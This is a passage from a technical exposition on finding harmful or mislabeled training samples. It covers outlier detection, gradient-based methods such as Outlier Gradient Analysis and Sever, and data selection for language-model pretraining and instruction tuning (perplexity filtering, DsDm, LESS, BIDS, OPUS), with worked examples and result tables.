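The first three networks used what they had learned from a single appearance of each character. The fourth fitted the training data almost as closely but could not apply the characters in new combinations. The value of a rare sample therefore depends on the network's design and regularisation as well as on the sample.

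Zhou and colleagues changed how strongly the networks fitted the rare characters but did not delete any. However, the numbers assigned to the characters were arbitrary, so a network trained without the rare samples could not have learned the numbers for those characters. The experiment is small and artificial, and Zhou and colleagues warn that memorising rare samples can do harm if the labels are wrong or if a rare feature coincides by chance with an unrelated one.

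### The case for outlier detection

Experiments with a single model and a fixed test set leave out some advantages of outlier detection. The first is that it can start before anyone has decided what to predict. A hospital that stores blood tests for future research has no loss function, no trained model and perhaps no labels, but it can still look for impossible values. If it waits until somebody defines a task, the people who could check the original records may have left.

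Most influence methods also need a validation set, whose data should be correct. Myrtakis and colleagues assume correct validation data for all of their scores except self-influence. Hara and colleagues held back 10,000 images, but a clinic with records of 200 patients would have to give up a large part of its data. An outlier detector can use all the records, with or without labels.

Outlier detection also usually takes far fewer computing resources. SGD-influence needs copies of the model's parameters from throughout training. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, the copies from a thousand training steps take up four terabytes. The user must also repeat the influence calculation after switching to another model, whereas an outlier score remains valid as long as the data stay the same.

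One cleaned table can serve many purposes. CleanML found that cleaning usually had the same kind of effect on different classifiers, although nearest-neighbour models were more sensitive to outliers. The paper describes this consistency as an advantage of cleaning data over designing a special model for each type of error. The effects varied much more between data sets, so a method that works on one table still needs testing on others.

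The strongest argument for removing outliers concerns broken records, which are of little use for any ordinary task. Suppose a table lists the weights of 1,000 patients, with a mean of 70 kilograms and a standard deviation of 15, and a clerk enters one weight in grams, as 70,000. This mistake raises the standard deviation to about 2,200. Many nearest-neighbour programs divide each column by its standard deviation before measuring distances. Two patients who weigh 50 and 90 kilograms would be 2.7 units apart without the mistake, but only 0.02 units apart with it. Weight would then have almost no effect on the distances, whatever the program is predicting.

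The mistake would hardly affect a decision tree, which only compares values with thresholds. But correcting the record does not make the tree worse, and it helps everyone who computes an average from the same table. An outlier detector finds the wrong entry immediately, without a validation set or a trained model.

The evidence against automatic cleaning applies less when a person makes the final decision. The methods in CleanML and in the study by Guha and colleagues replaced every flagged value without checking whether it was wrong. A person who uses outlier scores only to choose which records to inspect can correct the weight in grams and keep the census entry with a large investment income. CleanML did not test this for outliers, but it found that human corrections gave better models than the best automatic method on one table with missing values and another with wrong labels.

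Such inspection works best for accidental errors that stand out, because somebody who deliberately plants harmful samples can make them look ordinary.

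## Looking for outliers among gradients instead of inputs

A harmful sample can look ordinary in every column of a table and still have an unusual gradient once a model has trained on it. In the fertiliser example, when a clerk recorded the four-sack field's yield as 7.3 tonnes instead of 3.7, a detector on the inputs flagged the ten-sack field. But at the fitted slope of 1.107, the loss on the mislabeled field has a gradient of −23.0, the largest in magnitude of the five. An outlier detector works on any table of numbers, so it can score gradients as easily as inputs. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) propose cleaning data this way in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*.

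### From gradients to a smaller training set

The method has five steps.

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training sample at the trained parameters. This gives a table with one row per sample and one column per parameter.
3. Run an outlier detector on the rows. Chhabra and colleagues use either Isolation Forest or a cut-off on the size of the gradient. They measure size by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries, or by the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length.
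4. Remove the $k$ samples with the highest scores. The user sets $k$, the budget, in advance.
5. Retrain the model on the remaining samples.

The full gradient of a large network has millions of columns, so most experiments use only the last layer. For the CIFAR-100N photographs, even that layer has 51,200 columns, which a random projection replaces with a smaller number of randomly weighted sums. No step needs the Hessian. On CIFAR-10N, scoring took less than a second with a norm cut-off and about two seconds with Isolation Forest, compared with four seconds for DataInf and 23 for LiSSA.

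Unlike a score computed from the inputs, the gradient depends on the label, the loss and the model. The ten-sack field has the same input scores whether it gave 10 tonnes or 4, but its gradient differs. At 10 tonnes the gradient is −0.8, and two of the ordinary fields have larger ones. At 4 tonnes it is +26.9, more than twice the size of any other.

They cannot separate two evaluation targets, because the basic method does not use one. This table shows the gradients when the ten-sack field gave 4 tonnes, and the exact effect of removing each field:

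| Sacks on the field | Gradient | Removal effect, test fields with 1–4 sacks | Removal effect, test field with 8 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −2.9 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −10.2 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −12.5 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| 10 | +26.9 | −1.62 | +14.9 |

When only one field can be removed, Isolation Forest and both norm cut-offs remove the ten-sack field for either target. Removing this field is the best choice when the target is small doses, but the worst when it is eight sacks.

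### Why harmful samples might have unusual gradients

In the influence formula, only the last factor, the sample's own gradient, differs between training samples, so Chhabra and colleagues give it the "decisive role" in whether a sample helps or harms. They also observe that, after training has converged, most samples help and far fewer do harm. If harmful samples are few and only their gradients set them apart, an outlier detector might find them among the gradients. They hypothesize that a suitable detector exists, without specifying which one, and support this with tests, not a proof.

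The sample's gradient does not settle the matter alone. Write $v = H^{-1}\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ for the part of the formula that all samples share. A sample $z$ is harmful, according to the formula, when

$$v^\top \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) < 0.$$

The harmful gradients are those on one side of a flat boundary through zero, and the evaluation target determines which way the boundary faces. An L2 cut-off instead removes every gradient outside a sphere around zero. Two samples with exactly opposite gradients have the same norm, but if one is harmful, the other is equally helpful.

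Whether harmful samples are a minority also depends on the target. Chhabra and colleagues justify their observation by noting that the training loss is an average over all training samples. But if that average is the target, no sample is harmful, because training on all the data already gives the lowest possible value. For another target, harmful samples can be the majority. In the table, four fields in five are harmful for eight sacks, compared with one in five for small doses.

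*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), an older method with a similar design, does come with a theorem. It trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each sample's gradient, and finds the direction in which these centered gradients vary most. A sample's score is the square of its centered gradient's component in that direction. *Sever* removes some of the highest-scoring samples, retrains, and repeats until the variation is small enough. The idea is that a few bad samples can move a model far only if their gradients are large and point the same way.

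The theorem assumes that at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is bad, that the gradients of the good samples have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and that their average is close to the true average. With a probability of at least 90%, the method finds parameters at which the true average loss has a slope of at most about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a tolerance for imperfect training. This limit does not grow with the number of parameters. In a spam filter test with 1% planted samples, the error was 7.4% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with other ways of removing outliers, compared with 3% without planted samples. The guarantee only covers new data that resembles the good samples, so it does not apply to a cooperative that trains mostly on small doses and uses the model for large ones.

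### Finding wrong labels and improving the model

Chhabra and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on artificial data. When a straight line could separate the two classes, both influence scores and gradients distinguished the mislabeled samples from the correctly labeled ones. They then trained a small neural network on 250 samples from two classes shaped like interlocking half moons, with 20 of the samples mislabeled, and used another 100 samples for testing. This time the influence scores of the mislabeled samples were mixed in with the others, while most of their gradients were isolated.

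| Method | Labels correctly sorted into right and wrong (%) | Test accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 90 |
| Influence with the exact Hessian | 90 | 90 |
| LiSSA, DataInf or TracIn | 82 | 91 |
| Self-influence from DataInf | 90 | 87 |
| Gradients, Isolation Forest | 96 | 96 |
| Gradients, L1 or L2 cut-off | 98 | 87 |

A detector that flags nothing would sort 92% of the labels correctly, and all the influence methods did worse. The norm cut-offs sorted the labels best, with five mistakes in 250, but removing the samples they flagged lowered test accuracy by 3 percentage points. Isolation Forest made ten mistakes, and removing those it flagged raised test accuracy by 6 points.

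The percentage of correctly sorted labels counts every mistake equally, but the retrained model depends on which samples are removed. Deleting a few correct samples at the tip of a moon could shift the boundary there, while a wrong label surrounded by correct ones may do little damage. The mismatch could also be due to chance, since a single test sample changes the accuracy by a percentage point and retraining is random. In either case, a high score for finding wrong labels did not guarantee a better model.

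Harmful samples can also have correct labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for the ten training samples estimated to have most harmed the prediction for one misclassified test image. For handwritten digits, all ten had deliberately changed labels. For chest X-rays, only three of the ten did, although a fifth of all the training labels were wrong. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts.

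### Results on photographs with real labeling mistakes

The main test used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose labels contain real human mistakes. For each method, Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the 50,000 training images, retrained a ResNet-34 image classifier, and measured its accuracy on correctly labeled test images. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The label checks use only the probabilities that the trained model assigns to each label, and their row shows the best result of the three checks for each data set.

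| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Best of three label checks | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.94 |
| DataInf | 91.46 | 90.05 | 83.40 | 60.70 |
| LiSSA | 91.49 | 90.05 | 83.38 | 60.48 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
| Self-influence from LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
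| Self-influence from DataInf | 91.41 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 |
| Gradients, L1 cut-off | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Gradients, L2 cut-off | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Gradients, Isolation Forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

Some version of Outlier Gradient Analysis came first in every column, but by only 0.14 to 0.57 percentage points, and results for the same method typically varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points between runs. The winning version changed from column to column, and someone cleaning real data would have to choose one without these test results. The Isolation Forest version beat every rival method in three columns, by about a tenth of a point or less, and came behind most of them in the fourth. Cleaning the data with almost any method mattered more than which method was used. On CIFAR-100N, every method in the table gained at least 2 points.

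The comparison may also understate how well influence functions can work. Outlier Gradient Analysis uses no validation set, so Chhabra and colleagues ran the other methods without one too, and used them to estimate each sample's effect on the training loss. At the exact minimum of that loss, its gradient is zero, so the influence formula gives zero for every sample. Real training stops short of the minimum, but the remaining gradient may be a poor guide to test accuracy.

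The ranking was less stable on other data. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 40% of the labels changed at random, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.3% with Isolation Forest, but to 51.5% with either the L1 cut-off or DataInf. Chhabra and colleagues also changed 20% of the labels in four language tasks and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the 70% of samples that each method rated best. Isolation Forest on gradients did best on three tasks and tied with self-influence on the fourth.

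### Validation samples as the normal set

If the model will face data unlike its training data, Chhabra and colleagues suggest giving the detector gradients from that target data as examples of normal ones. They use a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the normal gradients and scores others by their position relative to it. A training sample is then an outlier if its gradient is unusual for the target data, even if similar gradients are common in the training set.

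They tried this on American census records, with a benchmark that Chhabra and colleagues had used in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*. The model predicts income, and the test data come from a later year, another state, or both, for example Michigan in 2018 after training on California in 2014. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Later year | Another state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
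| DataInf | 73.9 | 78.3 | 75.5 |
| Self-influence from DataInf | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Gradients, Isolation Forest | 77.1 | 78.9 | 77.5 |
| Gradients, one-class SVM with target samples | 77.7 | 80.6 | 78.4 |

Supplying target samples improved on Isolation Forest in all three settings, most clearly when the state changed. But the normal examples were the test set itself, including the labels needed to compute gradients. Chhabra and colleagues measured accuracy on the same records, so the gains could be smaller with a separate validation set. They call these results preliminary.

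Even with the right target samples, a detector that measures the distance between gradients can remove a helpful sample. At the fitted slope, the test field with eight sacks has a gradient of +4.4. The ten-sack field's gradient of +26.9 is 22.5 away from that, farther than the gradient of any other training field, so a distance score would again remove the one field that helps. An influence function multiplies the two gradients instead. They have the same sign, so the ten-sack field counts as helpful, and its large gradient makes it count as more helpful.

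Other methods with a reference set differ in whether they account for the direction of a sample's gradient. *Medix* (2025) looks for foreign samples in unlabeled data by measuring how far each sample's gradient is from the average gradient of known good data. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods that use the inner product or the angle between a sample's gradient and those of a reference set. Both measures retain information about direction that a distance discards.

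### How many samples to remove

An outlier score ranks the samples but does not show how many of them are outliers. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this limitation with outlier detection in general. With a budget of 5%, their method removes 2,500 of 50,000 images even if all the labels are right. If 40% of the labels are wrong, at least 36.8% of the remaining ones are still wrong.

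In the fertiliser example, removing a correctly labeled field along with the mislabeled one can make predictions worse. When the four-sack field is wrongly labeled 7.3 tonnes, its gradient of −23.0 is the largest in magnitude, but the ten-sack field, correctly labeled 10 tonnes, comes close with +21.4. The ten-sack field's gradient is large only because the wrong label has pulled the line too high. Removing the mislabeled field alone leaves an error of 0.0003 on small doses, while removing both fields leaves an error of 0.019. After removing the mislabeled field and retraining, the ten-sack field's gradient is only 1.2, smaller than that of the three-sack field. Removing samples in stages, as Sever does, would therefore show that the ten-sack field is not a problem.

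Chhabra and colleagues tried budgets from 2.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10N. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy with the L2 cut-off ranged from 82.99%, at the 5% budget, to 84.48%. LiSSA had the highest accuracy at any budget, 84.51% at 2.5%. They chose 5% after comparing test accuracies. A user could make a similar comparison only with a correctly labeled validation set.

A large gradient can also be a reason to keep a sample. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proposed measuring a sample's importance by its average gradient norm early in training. They also used a simpler substitute, the size of the error in the model's predicted probabilities. They lost no accuracy when they trained on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest error scores. But when they kept only 40% of the images, the best subset excluded roughly the 500 highest-scoring images, and it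 excluded more when they had changed some labels at random. They advise caution about excluding high-scoring samples without a validation set, because some may be the only examples of their kind.

### Wrong labels that the model has memorised

Wrong labels have large gradients only while the model still disagrees with them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, write the gradient of a classifier's loss on a sample with label $y$ as

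$$\nabla\ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla\varphi,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the label and $\varphi$ measures the lead of that label over the other classes. As $p_y$ rises from 0.1 to 0.999, the factor in front shrinks from 0.9 to 0.001, and the gradient norm can shrink with it.

Li and colleagues trained image classifiers until they had memorised 99 to 100% of their wrong labels. On the version of CIFAR-10N with the most mistakes, a wrong label then had a larger gradient norm than a right one in only about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Self-influence did no better. This fits the connection that *DIPBox* (2026) makes between the two scores. If the loss curves by at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

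$$g^\top H^{-1} g \le \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mu},$$

where $g$ is the sample's gradient, so a sample with a small gradient must also have a low self-influence.

How much mislabeled samples stand out by their gradients also depends on the type of network. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values during training. After training, mislabeled samples had clearly larger gradients in networks with it, but stood out much less in networks without it. ResNet-34, the classifier in the main test of Outlier Gradient Analysis, uses batch normalisation.

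Li and colleagues' own method discards the size of the gradient and keeps its pattern. They take the absolute values of a sample's gradient in four of the network's later blocks and divide them by their sum. They then find the other class whose average pattern is most similar and recompute the sample's gradient with that class as its label. They flag the sample if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fit the original class, so the method needs no cut-off or budget. For one of the classifiers in the same test, it ranked wrong labels above right ones in 96.5% of pairs. The patterns have to come from several layers, because with only the final classification layer, the average over 11 settings fell from 96% early in training to 65% after the network had memorised the wrong labels.

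Removing the flagged samples and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. On correctly labeled data, the method removed at most 1.2% of the samples and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. In 11 of the settings with wrong labels, about 94% of the samples it removed were mislabeled, compared with 85% for a rival method that trained four extra models, but accuracy after retraining was practically the same, at 90.2% and 90.3%. The method tends to miss mistakes between similar classes, and it detects only wrong labels, so it does not indicate whether a correctly labeled sample suits a particular target.

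### Rare groups among the gradients

Samples from a rare group and mislabeled samples can both have large gradients because the model gets them wrong. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, point out that the two need opposite treatment. A developer who wants a model to work for everyone should give the rare group more weight and discard the mislabeled samples.

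Zeng and colleagues separate rare groups from mislabeled or corrupted samples by clustering the gradients within each class. Members of a rare group tend to have similar gradients and form a cluster, while a mislabeled or corrupted sample is usually alone. They tested this on photographs of two types of bird against two types of background, where some combinations are rare. A standard clustering method recovered the true groups much better from gradients than from the network's representations of the images, scoring 0.72 versus 0.39 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and random grouping scores about 0.

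Isolation Forest can miss such clusters if it draws small subsets. Suppose a rare group has 100 members among 50,000 samples and each tree uses 256 samples. Each tree then contains about half a member of the group on average, so a member that does appear will usually be alone and as easy to isolate as a mistake. A norm cut-off cannot detect clusters because it scores each gradient without comparing it with the others.

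## Choosing text for language models: typical text or text that helps

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in billions of pages of text, mostly from the web. Developers can't read that much text, so they filter it with automatic scores. Some scores measure how typical a text is, and others estimate whether it will make the model better at chosen tasks.

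### Perplexity, an outlier score for text

A common score of the first kind is perplexity. A reference model, which may be much smaller than the model the developer wants to train, gives each token $t_j$ of a text $z$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{j} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j})\Big),$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the reference model was on average as unsure about the next token as if it had to pick from ten equally likely ones. The simplest filter drops the texts with the highest perplexity.

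This is outlier detection with a language model in place of an autoencoder. The reference model learns from many texts and gives a high score to text it predicts badly, just as an autoencoder gives a high score to an input it reconstructs badly. Neither score depends on the model the developer will train or on what that model is for.

What counts as unusual depends on the reference model's training data. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that some earlier projects took Wikipedia as their standard and dropped text with high perplexity as unnatural language. If the reference model is instead trained on a random part of the collection it will score, perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict for a model that knows the rest of the collection.

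Perplexity also treats repetition differently from most outlier scores. A page that repeats the same advertisement five hundred times is unusual, but its perplexity is very low because every token is easy to predict after the first few copies.

### Low, middle or high perplexity

Marion and colleagues tested whether predictable text is good training data. They used a reference model to measure the perplexity of a sample of web pages, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. They then trained models with 124 million parameters on 10% to 70% of the sample, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity range. Text from the middle of the range produced the best models, and the most predictable text produced the worst. With a reference model of 52 billion parameters, training on the middle half of the sample lowered perplexity on new web pages by about 1% compared with training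 on all of it.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, repeated the test on two collections and judged the models by 33 question-answering tasks. Their reference models had 125 million parameters and the final models had 1 billion. The table shows the average score, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100:

| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
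|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

On both Dolma and the Pile, keeping the most typical half of the text, as a strict outlier filter would, gave worse results than no filtering. Keeping the middle half gave the best results on Dolma but slightly worse results than no filtering on the Pile. General web pages make up 81% of Dolma but only 16% of the Pile, which also includes legal text, scientific papers and computer code. Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts which part of the range to keep for a new collection.

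These results do not show that unusual text is always worth keeping. Both studies used collections from which simple filters had already removed much of the worst text. A filter that drops only the most surprising 1% of the text might also do better than one that drops half.

The settings that worked best for the 1-billion-parameter models also helped models three times as large. On the Pile, the average rose from 18.63 to 20.67, and the model matched the one trained on all the data in 1.45 times fewer training steps. On Dolma, the gain was only 0.59 points. The extra computation is modest, since the developer has to train one small reference model and run it once over the collection.

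The gains were uneven across tasks. On the Pile, the larger model's score for world knowledge rose from 21.8 to 25.8, but its score for symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, fell from 4.9 to 2.9. Keeping the high-perplexity half had cut the shares of computer code and scientific papers to a third or less. Scores this close to random guessing are not very reliable, but a developer who needs a model for algebra has reason to test the filter first.

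The two ways of judging the models also gave opposite results. For the 1-billion-parameter model, filtering the Pile raised the average task score by 1.89 points but worsened perplexity on new Pile text from 7.83 to 8.51. A developer who judged the filter by test perplexity, as Marion and colleagues did in their main experiments, would have rejected it.

### Predicting the loss from the list of training texts

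Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, choose text by its effect instead. Given a target task, they look for the $k$ texts that give the lowest loss on it after training. Trying every subset is impossible, so they fit a formula that predicts the loss from the list of texts in the training set $S$. They call such a formula a datamodel, and theirs is a plain sum:

$$\hat L(S) = \sum_{z \in S} w_z.$$

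A text with a negative weight $w_z$ lowers the predicted loss. DsDm averages each text's weights over the examples of the target task and keeps the $k$ texts with the lowest averages.

One way to find the weights is to train many models on random subsets, record their losses and run a regression. If every text has a 50% chance of being in each subset and the formula includes a constant, the weights estimate the Banzhaf values with the sign reversed, because they predict loss instead of performance. Training thousands of language models takes too much compute, so Engstrom and colleagues use TRAK, which estimates the weights from the gradients of a few models.

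They compared DsDm with two standard ways of picking text that resembles a "high-quality" source. The first trains a classifier to tell the source from ordinary web text and keeps the pages that look most like the source. The second, DSIR, picks pages so that their short word sequences match those of the source. Both used a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages as the source. DsDm used three target tasks: completing a passage (LAMBADA), answering questions about a text (SQuAD) and quiz questions (Jeopardy). All methods chose from C4, and the final models had 1.3 billion parameters. These are average accuracies in per cent on 15 other tests, three in each group:

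| Tests | Random text | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm | Random text, twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

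Text that resembled good writing was no better overall than random text. A model trained on text selected by DsDm matched a larger model trained on random text with twice the computation, mainly because of its results on reading comprehension and world knowledge, the two groups of tasks most similar to DsDm's question-answering targets. The choice of targets does not fully explain DsDm's lead, because the classifier and DSIR still did not beat random text when they used the same three tasks as their source.

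The texts that DsDm picked often looked unhelpful. For SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, the other methods picked well-written passages on church history and Soviet government. DsDm picked a garbled dictionary entry and a sofa advertisement containing a question. It also ranked some question-and-answer pages among the worst texts. A model trained on the lowest-ranked texts did worse than one trained on random text. In a test of factual knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that texts with high influence scores did not always contain the fact being tested.

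DsDm has to compute gradients on four models of 125 million parameters each for every candidate text, about 222 billion tokens in total. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, scoring all the candidates takes roughly three times as much as training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. For a single run of that size, the selection would take more computation than it saves. It could save computation overall for larger models, or if the developer reuses the stored results for other targets.

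### Matching gradients to a few examples

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of TracIn to select samples for instruction tuning. The user supplies a few examples of the target task to guide the selection.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random 5% of the data with LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each of four passes.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each training sample. Compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
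3. Compute the average gradient of the target examples in the same way, separately for each subtask, such as each language of a multilingual test.
4. Score each training sample by the cosine similarity between its update and a subtask's gradient, summed over the checkpoints with their step sizes as weights. Take the highest score over the subtasks.
5. Keep the 5% of samples with the highest scores and fine-tune the final model on them.

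The cosine ignores the magnitude of the gradients. A sample's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and these averages tend to be larger for short answers. With a plain inner product, the method picked mostly short samples and produced worse models.

Xia and colleagues selected from about 270,000 samples. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, they compared the results with those of two methods that look for similar text. The tests are MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks):

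| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% with the most similar words | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% with the most similar internal representations | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

Across this model, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on all the data in five. Given one question about a passage in Bengali, the two similarity methods picked Bengali samples for other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English sample for the same task, answering a question from a passage.

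Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor and 17.7 gigabytes of storage, in addition to the brief fine-tuning. Selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute. Samples chosen with Llama-2-7B also worked for the other two models. Xia and colleagues warn that LESS gives two copies of a sample the same score, as if the second copy would help as much as the first.

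### High influence without improvement

LESS did worse when one model had to learn several skills. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to select data for fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on seven tasks at once, with the same number of target examples for each. When they selected 10% or 15% of the data, the average score was half a point lower than with random samples.

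The influence estimates were much larger for some tasks than others. They were highest for MMLU, so LESS selected many samples for that task. Yet with 15% of the data, LESS reached 64.6% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for random selection. This difference is small, but accuracy on BBH, another task for which LESS selected many samples, fell from 65.0% to 62.0% with 10% of the data.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the length of a task's answers affects the influence estimates. Answers range from a single letter in MMLU to many lines in a programming task. Across six of the seven tasks, average influence correlated at −0.77 with average answer length, so tasks with shorter answers tended to have higher influence. If length inflates the estimates for a task, samples can rank highly without teaching the model anything useful for that task. Taking the cosine did not remove the effect,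 perhaps because averaging over tokens also changes a gradient's direction.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. With six points, a correlation this strong arises by chance about 7% of the time. The seventh task, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, did not fit the pattern. Across individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.08. Dai and colleagues call length a partial explanation.

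Their remedy, BIDS, has two parts. First, it puts the estimates for all target examples on the same scale. With $A_{ij}$ for the influence of training sample $i$ on target example $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation over all training samples, it computes

$$A_{ij}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

This is the z-score, here applied to effects instead of inputs. Second, BIDS selects one sample at a time. For each candidate, it subtracts the average scores of the samples selected so far and finds the target example with the largest difference. It then adds the candidate whose largest difference is highest. Here is a small case with one quiz question and one programming problem as targets:

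| Sample | Influence on quiz | Influence on programming | Quiz, normalised | Programming, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.84 |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | −0.98 | 1.40 |
| D | 3 | 0.4 | −0.73 | 0.00 |

If there is room for two samples, choosing by highest raw score selects A and B, which both mainly help with the quiz. BIDS first selects C because it scores 1.40 for programming. The quiz is then poorly covered, and A offers the largest improvement there, 0.98 − (−0.98) = 1.96, so BIDS selects A next.

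With 5%, 10% and 15% of the data, BIDS reached average scores of 44.6, 46.0 and 46.1, 0.4 to 1.2 points above random selection and 0.7 to 1.6 points above LESS. It did not raise MMLU accuracy. Four passes over the 15% of the data that BIDS selected gave an average of 47.1, slightly higher than one pass over all the data (46.9) or four passes over all of it (46.7).

That last comparison depends on a single task, IFEval, on which the model trained on BIDS's selection scored 23.4 and the model trained for one pass over all the data scored 17.5. Without IFEval, BIDS averages 51.0, below the 51.8 for one pass over all the data. On competition mathematics, the model trained for four passes over all the data scored 32.3, compared with 26.9 for BIDS.

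### Selection at every step of pretraining

Pretraining datasets are far larger than instruction datasets. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which studies models for computer code, notes that the computation influence functions require has limited their use at this scale. It also warns that relying too heavily on them can make the data less diverse.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, reduce the cost by scoring texts while the model trains. At each step $t$, OPUS takes a batch of candidates and estimates how much each would lower the loss $L$ on a set of target texts:

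$$u(z) = \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)^\top P_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Without $P_t$, this is one term of TracIn. The matrix $P_t$ describes how the optimiser reshapes a gradient before updating the parameters. Adam, for example, divides each entry by the typical size of recent gradients for that parameter. This rescaling, like the Hessian, can reverse the sign of a score. If the target gradient is (1, 1), the text's gradient is (3, −1) and the typical sizes are 10 and 1, rescaling changes the dot product from 2 to −0.7.

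OPUS then draws texts at random, favoring those with higher scores. To avoid selecting many near-copies, it lowers the score of a text that resembles those already drawn. OPUS avoids computing full gradients for individual texts, so the selection adds only 4.7% to the computation.

OPUS raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) on ten benchmarks by 2.2 percentage points compared with random selection. Training on 30 billion selected tokens also gave better results than training on 200 billion unselected ones. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on scientific text, and training on half a billion selected tokens gave better results than training on the full three billion.

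The target texts come from the pretraining collection, but OPUS picks them for their similarity to benchmark questions. The benchmark results therefore show that OPUS can steer a model towards a target with little extra computation. They are weaker evidence about uses that the benchmarks do not cover.

### A general model has no single target

People use the same language model for letters, tax questions and computer programs, so its developer has to choose an evaluation target that represents all of these uses. The usual choice is a weighted average over several tasks. As with the spam filter for English and Welsh mail, the weights then determine whether a text that helps one task and harms another counts as helpful.

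The choice of target affects the results. When Engstrom and colleagues used only LAMBADA as the target for DsDm, the model had worse world knowledge than one trained on random text. Using all three targets gave the best overall accuracy. Tests on toxic text and on different types of instructions showed similar conflicts between goals.

A longer list of tasks reduces the problem, but any list omits uses that nobody has thought of yet. Using a list also makes a text's score depend on which tests are available. Filtering by perplexity doesn't require a target, but the results on the Pile and Dolma show that the developer still has to choose which part of the perplexity range to keep, and needs some test to make that choice.

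### Measuring influence without a task

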